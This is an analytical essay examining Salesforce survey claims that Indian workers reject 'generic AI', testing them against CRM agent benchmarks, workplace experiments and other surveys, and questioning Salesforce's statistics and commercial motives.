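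Workers who have used a tool can reliably report that its answers were not useful, but they may only be guessing why. Their explanations therefore need checking against evidence that does not depend on workers' opinions, such as tests of AI agents and experiments in which companies gave a tool or training to randomly chosen staff.

### One bad answer, three complaints

Suppose a customer tells the furniture retailer that her sofa arrived with a torn arm and that she returned it nine days ago but still has no refund. To give a useful reply, an assistant needs access to the order system, which records what she paid and when the warehouse received the sofa, and to the refund policy, which might require payment within seven days. Without either, it can only say that refunds usually take five to ten working days and refer her back to the retailer.

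The support worker who has to rewrite this reply could say that it lacked business context, or that it was generic, since it would suit any shop. If she had found no way to set the tool up for damage claims, she could also complain that she couldn't personalise it.

The three problems can occur separately. An assistant with every order record might still write bland, padded replies. Another might apply the refund policy correctly but have no setting for the length of its explanations, so a support worker with 40 emails to answer gets the same long explanation as an accountant checking the month's refunds.

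The three Indian percentages add up to 96, but it is unknown how many people chose more than one reason. The share of respondents with this kind of complaint could be anywhere from about a third, if the same people chose all three, to nearly all, if nobody chose more than one. Respondents may have seen a difference between business context and generic outputs, since the share choosing the first was 12 points above average in India and the share choosing the second was only one point above. If both phrases described the same experience, both shares should be well above average, though in such a small group the mismatch could be chance.

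### What happens when an AI agent has the company's data

Salesforce's own researchers tested how well AI agents work when they have access to business context, which the retailer's assistant lacked. For *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) created two fictional companies inside Salesforce's software, one selling to businesses and one to consumers, with about 84,000 records between them. They let nine AI models search these records and gave them 19 kinds of task, such as sending a complaint to the right team or checking whether a price quote broke company rules.

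The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed about 58% of "single-turn" tasks, in which the whole request came in one message. It completed about 35% when another AI model played a user who revealed the details gradually, so the agent had to ask for them. "Single-turn" refers to the conversation, and the agent could search the records several times before answering, so TechSpot's description of these tasks as ones that "require just one step" is misleading.

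The two headline figures come from different fictional companies. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for both.

| Skill | Business seller, one message | Business seller, conversation | Consumer seller, one message | Consumer seller, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a set workflow | 83% | 55% | 90% | 40% |
| Checking against company policy | 41% | 27% | 42% | 26% |
| Finding and using information in text | 35% | 21% | 36% | 20% |
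| Querying the database | 58% | 38% | 65% | 36% |
| Average | 54% | 35% | 58% | 30% |

At the consumer company, which is more like the furniture retailer, the average fell from 58% to 30%. The text scores may be a little too low, because the researchers graded some answers by how many words matched a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words could lose marks.

The policy scores matter most for the refund. The agent could search the company's rules, but it correctly judged whether something complied with them less than half the time. The retailer's support worker could not easily tell whether an assistant had failed to find the refund policy or had found it and misapplied it. She might report a lack of business context in both cases, but connecting the policy documents would solve only the first.

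Huang and colleagues also read 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed conversations. In nine, the agent had not collected all the information it needed from the user. Access to more company records would not have supplied the missing information, because only the user had it.

*CRMWeaver* (2025) gives later results on the same tasks. Training a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on this kind of work and adding a memory raised its score from about 20% to 56% to 57%. The memory alone added only about four points. The company records stayed the same, so the improvement came mostly from the model's skill in using them. This is also the nearest thing to objective evidence for the complaint about personalisation, although the training adapted the model to a field of work, whereas the survey's respondents wanted tools adapted to their own roles.

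### Newer models

The 58% result is from 2025, but it can look more recent because Huang and colleagues republished the same figures in a journal in 2026. Newer models score higher on other tests of customer-service and sales work, but the scores vary widely from test to test.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), another Salesforce project, tested 16 models in October 2026 on 555 tasks in which the agent had to change records as well as find them. An agent succeeded at a task only if it passed every check. Success rates ranged from 64% to 84%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring highest. Customer support was by far the hardest of nine business areas, with the models averaging 56% and the best reaching 68%.

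Some failures would be hard for a worker to notice. In one case, the agent gave a correct reply about a $15.50 purchase but had put the purchase through twice, which doubled the customer's loyalty points. For the four models that the researchers checked for this, grading only the reply would have raised the success rate by about 11 percentage points. Results also varied from round to round. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 86% over three rounds but completed only 78% of the tasks in all three.

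*Salesforce Koa* (2026), a paper about a language model that Salesforce developed, reports that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both scored 91% on a set of 97 similar tasks. These tasks are probably much easier than those in CRMArena-Pro, because GPT-4.1, which came out shortly before CRMArena-Pro, scored 82% on them. The 91% is therefore not directly comparable with the earlier 58%.

Models score lower on a test that covers a wider range of office work. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) reported in July that the best model, Claude Fable 5, completed 51% of tasks in systems for human resources, IT support, customer service and other work. It passed 79% of the individual checks, but a task counted as failed if any check was missed. Scores were lowest in human resources (26%) and IT support (28%), where agents had to follow detailed policies. GPT-5.5 scored 47% on this test, compared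 with 81% on CRM-Agent-Bench and 91% on the 97 tasks.

The older scores may better reflect what the survey's respondents experienced, since their pilots used models from 2025 or earlier. But all of these tests used simulated companies, and many of the pilots may have used simple chatbots that were never meant to change records.

The benchmarks support part of the complaint about context. No assistant can answer the refund question without the order record. But agents that have the records still fail often enough that missing data cannot fully explain bad answers.

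A direct test would give a random half of the retailer's ten support staff a tool with access to the orders, and the other half the same tool without that access. Innovative Human Capital's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI* describes a workplace experiment that came fairly close, run by Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram, Biemann and Puranam (2026) with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some teams received an assistant that drew on the firm's own knowledge, and their members became more central in the firm's networks for collaborating and sharing knowledge. The other teams had no assistant, so the result combines the effect of company knowledge with the effect of having an assistant.

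### Do workers' own tools have company data?

In the separate American survey that Salesforce ran with YouGov in December 2025, 76% said their preferred AI tools lacked access to company data or work context. Salesforce does not say how many people this percentage is based on. The base is at most the survey's 517 employed respondents, and may be only those who use AI at work.

The survey supports the claim that missing context is common, but it doesn't show that missing context makes pilots fail. The question was about the tools people preferred, and three quarters of those tools lacked access to company data. Since people liked these tools anyway, the same lack in a failed pilot explains little by itself. In the Agentic Workplace Study, missing context was not among the three reasons Americans gave most often.

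Workers who used AI both inside and outside their work systems expected secure access to company data to help, though they did not yet have tools with that access. Of this group, 60% said it would improve the quality of their work, and 62% said it would reduce the time they spent searching for information.

According to *AI adoption gap in Indian enterprises*, 32% of employees in India told the Workday survey mentioned earlier that AI was deeply embedded in their organisation's core systems, while 89% said it had improved their daily work. Even if all of the 32% had seen an improvement, at least 57% of respondents had seen one without deeply embedded AI. Shallow integration evidently doesn't prevent people from finding AI useful, though it may limit how useful it is.

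The Indian figures appear to come from a global survey described in Workday's *New Research Reveals the Reason Work Feels Harder Than It Should*. The Harris Poll questioned 6,100 people in finance, human resources, IT and operations, all of whom already used AI at organisations with at least 500 employees. Workday weighted the British sample towards directors and more senior staff. If it did the same in India, many of the 32% had some responsibility for the systems they were describing.

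### Insufficient training

Lack of training can produce the same bad reply as lack of data. A support worker who types "write a polite answer to this customer" might get a vague paragraph about five to ten working days. A colleague who has learned to paste in the date the customer's sofa arrived at the warehouse, the relevant refund rule and a good reply from last month might get a draft that needs only one correction. The first worker might report generic outputs, even though a short lesson would have fixed them.

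Salesforce offers its own evidence that training helps. It lists training among the shared characteristics of the 500 or so workers who made AI a consistent or core part of their work. But it published no figure for other workers' training. If they received just as much, training would not explain the difference in AI use.

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., all of whom had Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In the individual part, one group received standard training in Copilot's features, while the other learned to treat it as a "thought partner", giving it background and feedback over several rounds. Each person then wrote a response to concerns about AI at the company. The "thought partner" training was associated with better documents, but only among the highest-quality ones.

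The evidence is weak. The standard group worked in the morning and the other group in the afternoon, so the time of day could have affected the results. The analysis covered only 210 documents from the 388 participants, and the AI model that graded them may have favoured longer ones. Since both groups received training, the experiment cannot show whether either kind of training is better than no training.

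*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) is a larger study covering a wider range of workplaces, based on a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces. AI chatbots were more widely used and more useful where employers encouraged their use and invested in training or in-house models. But the study did not assign training at random, and better-run employers may do all of these things and also have fewer failed projects for other reasons.

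A trial at a large European bank should provide a much better answer. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro et al., 2026) is a registered plan to randomly assign about 10,000 employees to four groups, which would receive training, email reminders, both or neither. Comparing the group that receives only training with the group that receives nothing would isolate the effect of training. The registration contains no results. For now, the complaint about training is plausible and has some support, but nobody has measured how many failed pilots training would have saved.

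### Too many tools

At the retailer, support staff might use one AI tool to draft replies, another to translate them and a third to summarise long complaints, none of which connects to the order system. Moving one customer's details between four windows could take longer than typing the reply, even if each tool did well in its own pilot.

In Salesforce's American survey, workers who used AI inside and outside their work systems switched between four AI options on average. Workday found that 56% of its Indian respondents spent at least half their effort coordinating across systems and teams. Neither figure shows how many pilots failed for this reason, and Workday's figure covers all business systems, including those without AI.

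Workday also claims a benefit from integration. ERP Today's *Workday Research Shows Why AI Alone Is Not Fixing Busywork* reports that organisations with AI embedded in core workflows were 1.8 times as likely to report cutting task time by a quarter or more. The comparison relies on respondents' own estimates, and organisations able to integrate AI may be more efficient anyway.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measured workers' behaviour directly. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave Copilot to a random half of 7,137 workers for six months. Copilot was built into the email, document and meeting software they already used, so they didn't need a separate window. It could also search their messages and meeting transcripts, which gave it some business context.

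Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours, and the researchers estimate a saving of 3.6 hours for people who used it in more than half of the weeks. Time in meetings did not change significantly, although workers used Copilot most in meetings. A worker can change how she reads email without consulting anyone, but everyone has to agree to shorten a meeting. Similarly, the retailer's support staff could draft replies faster and still wait just as long for the warehouse to confirm that a sofa has arrived.

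The typical worker with access used Copilot in only 39% of weeks, so building a tool into familiar software did not make using it a habit. The firms did not give Copilot to the control group, though some workers in that group got it anyway. The experiment therefore measured the effect of offering an integrated assistant, but did not test whether integration is better than a separate tool. None of the experiments varied the number of AI tools. Of the five reasons, this one has the least outside evidence, although it may be the easiest for workers to judge from their own experience.

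The Gap experiment does show that a poorly designed workflow can worsen results. In another part of the experiment, pairs of employees wrote a one-page plan for using AI. Some worked however they liked, while others had to meet by video, discuss the plan and have Copilot draft it from the transcript. The pairs assigned this procedure produced far fewer documents, and those were of lower quality. Of the 165 people whose behaviour the researchers could classify, 77 couldn't meet their partner online, 51 met but didn't use Copilot together, and only 37 followed the procedure as intended. If this had been a pilot, participants might have blamed the AI for what was largely a scheduling problem.

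### Causes missing from the published list

Salesforce has not published percentages for cost, security, unclear goals or lack of management support as reasons for failure. Without the questionnaire, it is unclear whether respondents could choose these reasons or write in their own. The list had at least one option beyond the five published for India, because the Singapore release includes low trust in outputs. Salesforce called the Indian reasons "top reasons", so other options may have ranked lower.

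Of the reasons workers gave for failed pilots, unclear goals have the best support from outside the survey. TechSpot reports that in a 2025 Gallup poll of American employees, 44% said their workplace was introducing AI, but only 22% had received a clear plan. The challenge employees mentioned most often was the lack of a clear use for AI.

Experimental evidence supports this complaint. Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning studied 515 fast-growing startups for *Mapping AI into Production* (2026). All the firms received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. Some also learned how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, and these firms found 44% more uses for it. Since the tools and technical training were the same, the difference came from knowing where AI could be used. Startups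 can reorganise more freely than a large Indian bank, where the same advice might have less effect.

The choice of task also matters within a single company. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes randomised experiments at a large online retailer that added generative AI to several parts of its business. The effect on sales ranged from no detectable change to a 16.3% increase, depending on how much AI could improve on the retailer's existing processes. A pilot in a process that already works well may fail even if the tool has plenty of data and the staff know how to use it. Participants might describe that tool as generic because it added nothing they needed.

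Management could explain some of the differences between companies. In the Copilot experiment, workers with access used it in an average of 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. A worker's firm explained about 26% of the variation in use, compared with 12% for the worker's previous habits and less than 5% for the industry. Dillon and colleagues suggest training and management practices as possible reasons, but could not measure either.

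Security concerns can be the reason a pilot lacks the context workers say it needs. A company that worries about leaks may refuse to connect the pilot to its customer records, leaving the assistant with no knowledge of the customers. The worry is reasonable, since Gemini 2.5 Pro refused fewer than 1% of requests for confidential information in one part of the CRMArena-Pro tests. Explicit instructions to protect such information raised the refusal rate to 24%, but the model's score on two ordinary customer-facing tasks fell from 39% to 33%.

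Ordinary staff are least likely to know about cost. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5 cost $0.93 per attempted task in its test, or about $1.80 per completed task, excluding the cost of connecting the systems and correcting mistakes. If the retailer ended its pilot because it cost too much, the ten support staff might know only that the tool was gone, and tell Salesforce it failed because of some problem they had noticed while using it.

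## Do the data support Salesforce's explanation?

Some AI pilots do fail because the tool lacks company data, but Salesforce used its survey to make three broader claims: that Indian workers reject "generic AI" rather than AI itself, that getting through failed pilots leads workers to adopt AI, and that India has many sceptics because experience has raised workers' expectations. The published figures give the first claim a little support and the other two almost none.

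### Do Indian workers reject "generic AI"?

The complaint closest to this claim is that a tool's outputs were generic. Of the Indian workers who gave reasons for a failure, 31% chose it, compared with 30% globally. In a group of about 50 people, that difference is less than one person. Workers in Singapore made this complaint most often, at 40%. Generic outputs may well be a problem in India, but if they are just as much of a problem elsewhere, they do not explain why more Indians report failed pilots.

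Salesforce has a better case with missing business context, which 34% of the Indian group cited, compared with 22% globally. If only people who had reported an unsuccessful pilot gave reasons, then 13% of all Indian respondents (34% of 38%) saw a pilot fail and blamed missing context, compared with 6% globally (22% of 28%). A twofold difference would be unlikely to arise by chance in a single comparison, but the Indian 13% is only about 16 people, and Salesforce could choose which of several reasons to compare. Its India release gave a global figure only for this reason, although Salesforce had published the global figure for generic outputs three weeks earlier in its Singapore release.

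Workers can complain about an AI tool without rejecting it. A worker might tell YouGov that her company's pilot produced generic text and still use ChatGPT every morning. In the MIT NANDA paper, the source of Salesforce's figure that 95% of pilots fail, general-purpose tools succeeded more often than specialised ones.

Salesforce's explanation would be harder to support if workers who had seen a pilot fail gave up AI altogether, including tools they chose themselves. It would also count against the explanation if those workers objected to AI for reasons that better data can't fix, such as fear of losing their jobs, or if pilots with full access to company data failed as often as pilots without it. Salesforce has published nothing on any of these possibilities.

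Salesforce also did not treat low use of AI as evidence against its claim. In Singapore, where only 6% of workers reported core use, it concluded that workers "are not resistant to AI in principle" and that poor tools were holding them back. It therefore reached the same conclusion from nearly the lowest core use in the study as from the highest.

### Do failed pilots lead to adoption?

In the original version of its American story, in May 2026, Salesforce suggested that Americans were perhaps "not failing enough" and wrote that workers in the countries with the highest adoption "tried, tried again, and got it right". It later removed both phrases. In the revised text, Salesforce said that workers in those countries were more likely to report "working through unsuccessful AI pilots before reaching consistent usage", and that "Iteration — not perfection — appears to be the path to graduation".

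The new wording sounds more cautious but makes a stronger claim, because "before" specifies the order of events. Salesforce says respondents were asked whether they had ever experienced an unsuccessful pilot. Their answers do not show whether the failure came before or after they began using AI regularly.

Both versions rely on a chart of 13 countries, whose figures are in the earlier table. The share reporting an unsuccessful pilot is barely correlated with the share reporting core use (r = 0.18). With so few countries, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.4 to 0.7.

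| Countries included | Correlation between unsuccessful pilots and core use |
|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.18 |
| Without Italy | 0.59 |
| Without Italy and India | 0.45 |

Italy changes the result because it has the second-highest core use but the fewest reports of unsuccessful pilots. It should still be included, because a country that adopted AI without failed pilots is a reason to doubt Salesforce's theory that they lead to adoption. Leaving out India as well as Italy lowers the correlation to 0.45, which is not statistically significant with 11 countries.

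Salesforce also drew a trend line through the dots. According to the chart's code, the line rises from 7.5% core use at the left edge to 13.5% at the right, a gain of six points. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, finds the one with the smallest total squared distance from the dots. For the 13 countries, that line gains less than three points. Salesforce's line makes the relationship look about twice as steep, and the company has not said how it drew it.

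### Why country averages cannot settle it

Above the chart, Salesforce wrote that "Active AI users report more setbacks with past pilots than non-adopters". This claim is about people, but each dot on the chart is a country, and a pattern among countries doesn't necessarily hold among the people in them.

A country with more core users of AI can have more failed pilots even if no core user has seen one fail. In a hypothetical country with 100 respondents, 16 people could report core use and 40 a failed pilot. In another with 100 respondents, the numbers could be 8 and 20. The country with more core users has more failures, as Salesforce would expect. But in both countries, all the failures could have been reported by people who don't rely on AI, the opposite of what the chart seems to show. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring individual behaviour from group averages the ecological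 fallacy.

India's real figures leave the same uncertainty. Of the 120 respondents, about 19 reported core use and about 46 reported an unsuccessful pilot. All 19 core users might be among the 46, or none of them might be. Salesforce has the individual answers and could check how much the groups overlap. Its statement about active users may come from such a comparison, but it has published only the country averages.

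Even if core users do report more failures, those failures may not have helped them. The most obvious alternative explanation is that some companies run more pilots. If one retailer tries two AI tools and another tries ten, and half the tools work at each, the first ends up with one useful tool and one failure, and the second with five of each. Staff at the second retailer have more chances to make AI a core part of their work and more chances to see a pilot fail, even though no failure contributed to any success.

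Other causes would produce the same pattern. People who rely on AI probably take more interest in their employer's projects and hear about more of the failures. Respondents who tend to say yes to survey questions would report both core use and failed pilots. If the panel reached mostly large technology companies in one country and a wider range of employers in another, both figures would be higher in the first.

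These explanations lead to different advice. If the number of pilots matters, a company should try more tools and need not value the failures. If companies learn from failures, they should spend time reviewing them. A single survey can't show which explanation is right, however many people it includes, but researchers could find out by following companies over several years and comparing those whose first pilot failed with similar companies whose first pilot succeeded.

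### Why do half of Indian respondents call themselves sceptics?

Salesforce's release presents India as a leader in AI adoption, yet 49% of the Indian workers surveyed were sceptics. Salesforce attributed this scepticism to higher expectations among workers with more exposure to AI.

Countries with more core use tend to have fewer sceptics, the opposite of what we would expect if exposure generally had this effect. The correlation across the 13 countries is about −0.39, or −0.60 without India. Salesforce itself pointed out in its American story that more sceptical countries were slightly less likely to have adopted AI, yet it explained India's result by the opposite relationship. A line fitted to the other 12 countries would predict about 25% sceptics in a country with India's core use, and India has almost twice that.

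Salesforce's figures for individual workers don't fit the explanation either. Salesforce reported that 76% of the roughly 500 respondents who used AI as a consistent or core part of their work were AI advocates. Across the whole survey, 37% were sceptics, so at most 63% were advocates. The people with the most exposure to AI were therefore less sceptical than average. Salesforce wrote that these workers "become" advocates, but people who already liked AI may have used it more.

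Core use cannot account for most of India's sceptics, even if Indian workers are different. About 59 respondents called themselves sceptics, and only 19 reported core use. Even if all 19 were sceptics, about 40 others did not consider AI part of their core workflow. They may have had other exposure to AI, such as occasional use or a disappointing pilot.

Across the 13 countries, those where a higher share of workers reported an unsuccessful pilot tended to have fewer sceptics (a correlation of about −0.35). In Japan, 34% reported an unsuccessful pilot and 20% were sceptics, while in the United Kingdom the figures were 19% and 53%. This pattern gives little support to the simpler explanation that disappointing pilots caused the scepticism in India, although India had the most reports of failure. But these are country averages, so disappointment could still explain some of the scepticism within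 India.

### How people can trust AI and still be sceptics

Elsewhere, Salesforce has presented Indians as enthusiastic about AI. Its American story cited Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, saying that countries like India "exceeded 80% in trust and consistent AI usage" while the United States was at around 50% on both. The two countries are about 30 points apart on those measures but only four points apart on scepticism (49% and 53%), a difference of about five people in samples of 120.

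The wording of the question could account for this. If "sceptic" and "advocate" were the only two answers, neither fit a worker who finds AI useful but checks every figure it gives her. She might choose "sceptic" because "advocate" suggests someone who recommends AI to others, even though she would say yes if asked whether she trusts AI in general.

The invented numbers in this table show how that could produce both results.

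| Out of 100 people | Country resembling India | Country resembling the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust AI | 20 | 50 |
| Trust AI but check what it produces | 29 | 3 |
| Recommend AI to others | 51 | 47 |
| **Would say they trust AI** | 80 | 50 |
| **Would choose "sceptic" over "advocate"** | 49 | 53 |

The two countries have almost the same share of sceptics, but most sceptics in the first are careful users, while nearly all of those in the second distrust AI. The Stanford and Salesforce figures come from different people answering different questions, so the real groups could look quite different from these.

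This reading fits Salesforce's theory better, because careful users might well have high expectations. But they might also have learned to be careful from their profession or their employer. An auditor, for example, checks figures whether they come from an AI tool or a junior colleague. To test the theory, Salesforce would need to offer a middle option and ask how long each person had been using AI.

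### Three countries, one remedy

Salesforce told a different story about each country and then gave its business leaders much the same advice.

| | India | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sceptics | 49% | 29% | 53% |
| Core use | 16% | 6% | 4% |
| Unsuccessful pilot | 38% | 31% | 26% |
| Salesforce's explanation | Experienced workers expect more than generic AI can give | Willing workers have had poor rollouts | Tools give generic, untrustworthy outputs, and perhaps too few pilots have failed |
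| Salesforce's advice | Agents connected to business data and personalised for each role, with training | AI that is trusted, grounded in business context and built into daily work | Training, with secure, context-aware AI built into existing tools and tailored to each role |

If Salesforce gives the same advice whether workers' scepticism and use of AI are high or low, the survey results cannot be what led it to that advice. The same remedy can still suit different problems. Connecting a tool to company records, for example, might help both an Indian bank whose staff use AI all day and an American one whose staff avoid it.

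The advice also closely matches the company's revenue categories. Salesforce (2026) told investors that it would report revenue in two main categories, "Agentforce Apps" and "Data 360, Platform & Other". Data 360 is its product for combining a company's data. A business that followed the India release's advice to buy agents and connect them to its data could spend money in both categories.

### An explanation that came before the survey

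Salesforce was already blaming failed AI pilots on missing context before YouGov began the survey fieldwork in December 2025. Salesforce's *Why 95% of AI Pilots Fail* (2025) appeared on 12 November. In it, Srini Tallapragada, the company's president and chief engineering and customer success officer, attributes the 95% figure to an MIT study and blames the failures on five gaps: unclear goals, agents that sit outside the systems where people work, missing context, late attention to governance, and weak infrastructure. He describes a "prompt doom loop" in which workers keep rewriting their requests to supply facts the agent should already have.

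By the following May, Salesforce was giving a simpler explanation. In CIO&Leader's *95% of AI pilots fail*, Mankiran Chowhan, who heads sales and distribution at Salesforce India, says that pilots fail "largely because they are not grounded in the context of enterprise data" and describes Salesforce's connected systems as the answer. The 95% did not measure the failure rate of pilots, as explained earlier, and Salesforce's own survey does not support "largely", since only about a third of the Indian group blamed missing context. When the interviewer asked what separates companies that earn a return from the rest, Chowhan pointed to the choice of use case.

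An explanation that predates the data can still be correct. The survey could have tested it fairly if Salesforce had also asked about successful pilots. If 22% of workers with a failed pilot and 22% of workers with a successful one said that the tool lacked context, then lack of context would not explain why some pilots fail and others succeed.

Salesforce came closer to such a comparison a month after the India release. Its *New Study of 2,025 Agentic AI Leaders* (2026) covers people in 20 countries who influence decisions to buy AI agents. In May 2026, 30% of them (about 600) had fully deployed agents, 47% were running pilots and 23% were still evaluating. The study found that data readiness "doesn't separate those who have deployed AI agents from those who haven't". Only 31% of the deployers had fully unified their data before launch.

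Data did seem to matter after deployment. Organisations that unified the relevant data first reported a meaningful return after 7.3 months on average, compared with 8.8 months for those that launched first and fixed their data later. A somewhat higher share of employees also used AI regularly where it was built into the company's applications (55%) than where it was connected but outside the core systems (47%). But organisations with lighter oversight of their agents also reported a return sooner, after 7.2 months compared with 9.3, which is hard to reconcile with Salesforce's conclusion that preparation matters more than speed.

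When asked what had helped their most autonomous agents succeed, 36% of deployers chose clean, accessible data and 36% chose a narrowly defined task. Tools native to the platform, which are part of what Salesforce sells, tied for last of the ten factors at 30%. Salesforce deserves credit for publishing that result. But all ten factors were within six points of each other, so the ranking is weak evidence that data in particular caused the success. The returns are also self-reported, by people who may have approved the purchase.

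### How Salesforce's own agents have performed

If missing context is the main reason pilots fail, and Agentforce supplies that context, its customers should find it easier to move from trials to wide use. The independent evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether they do.

In August, TechRadar reported on a survey of Salesforce's partners by the investment bank TD Cowen. A third saw strong interest in Agentforce, while 56% expected interest to come but said customers needed time. The share of partners who met or beat their sales targets had fallen from 43% to 33% in one quarter, and TD Cowen called adoption "subdued". An earlier study by KeyBanc Capital Markets found that customers' data was not good enough for them to benefit fully from AI agents, and that customers were also dissatisfied with Agentforce's maturity.

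KeyBanc's finding about data supports Salesforce's diagnosis, though it also suggests that buying Agentforce does not fix the problem. The complaint about maturity points to a fault in the product. Huang and colleagues at Salesforce found a similar weakness in 2025: the best AI agents failed at many tasks even with all the necessary records available.

Sales have nevertheless grown quickly. *Salesforce drops 'Agentforce' from product names* (Dina, 2026) reports that Agentforce revenue had risen by more than 240%, even as Salesforce removed the word from the names of some of its biggest products. Salesforce had added it to about two dozen products less than a year before. *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Agentforce was bringing in over $1.5 billion a year by the second quarter of Salesforce's 2027 financial year. That is roughly 3% of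 the company's total revenue at its current rate.

Salesforce left the Agentforce figure out of its next results, on 2 December. It instead reported that its agents had completed 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, up from a recalibrated 4 billion the quarter before. As Faisal notes, this measures how much customers use the agents, not how much they pay. It also doesn't measure whether the tasks were useful.

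Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, reports that chief executive Marc Benioff described an "incredible acceleration" in the use of the company's AI products. Total revenue rose 13%, but Salesforce forecast growth of only 8% to 10% for the following quarter, and its shares fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading. During the quarter it completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin, a customer-service AI company, and agreed to buy another, Cresta, for $2.7 billion. It also launched ChatGPTforce, which gives ChatGPT access to a company's Salesforce data, after similar links to Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. If general-purpose assistants lack context, Salesforce can now profit from supplying it even when workers prefer another company's assistant.

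None of these figures is a failure rate for Agentforce pilots. Revenue can grow while many pilots fail, since customers pay during trials too. The usage statistics in Salesforce's Agentic Enterprise Index do not show the failure rate either, because they cover only businesses that Salesforce describes as "consistently leveraging agents". A customer that tried Agentforce for three months and dropped it would probably not be included.

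### Can a seller be right?

Salesforce could reply that it knows about these problems because it sells the products. Tallapragada oversees engineering, customer support and the sales teams in India and South-East Asia. In his article, Salesforce says he has spoken to hundreds of chief information officers and the company has worked with customers on more than 12,000 Agentforce deployments. Someone in that position may notice a missing connection to the order system long before an academic researcher does. The diagnosis also doesn't depend only on Salesforce's word, because no assistant can tell a customer when a refund will arrive without seeing the order.

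That experience makes Salesforce's explanation plausible, but it gives Salesforce a selective view of failure, because companies come to it with problems they think its software can solve. A firm that dropped a pilot because the task was a poor fit for AI, or because typing the reply was quicker, has little reason to contact Salesforce.

Salesforce could also point out that YouGov ran the survey, which is a good reason to doubt that Salesforce invented responses or let workers know who was asking. But Salesforce may still have influenced the questions. YouGov states that it designed the questionnaire for *ANZ C-suite perspectives on agentic AI* (2025), an earlier survey of 487 executives in Australia and New Zealand, "in consultation with Salesforce". If the two companies worked the same way on the Agentic Workplace Study, Salesforce helped decide which reasons for failure respondents could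 choose from. The sentence about "generic AI" appears in a Salesforce press release, and running the fieldwork does not make YouGov responsible for it.
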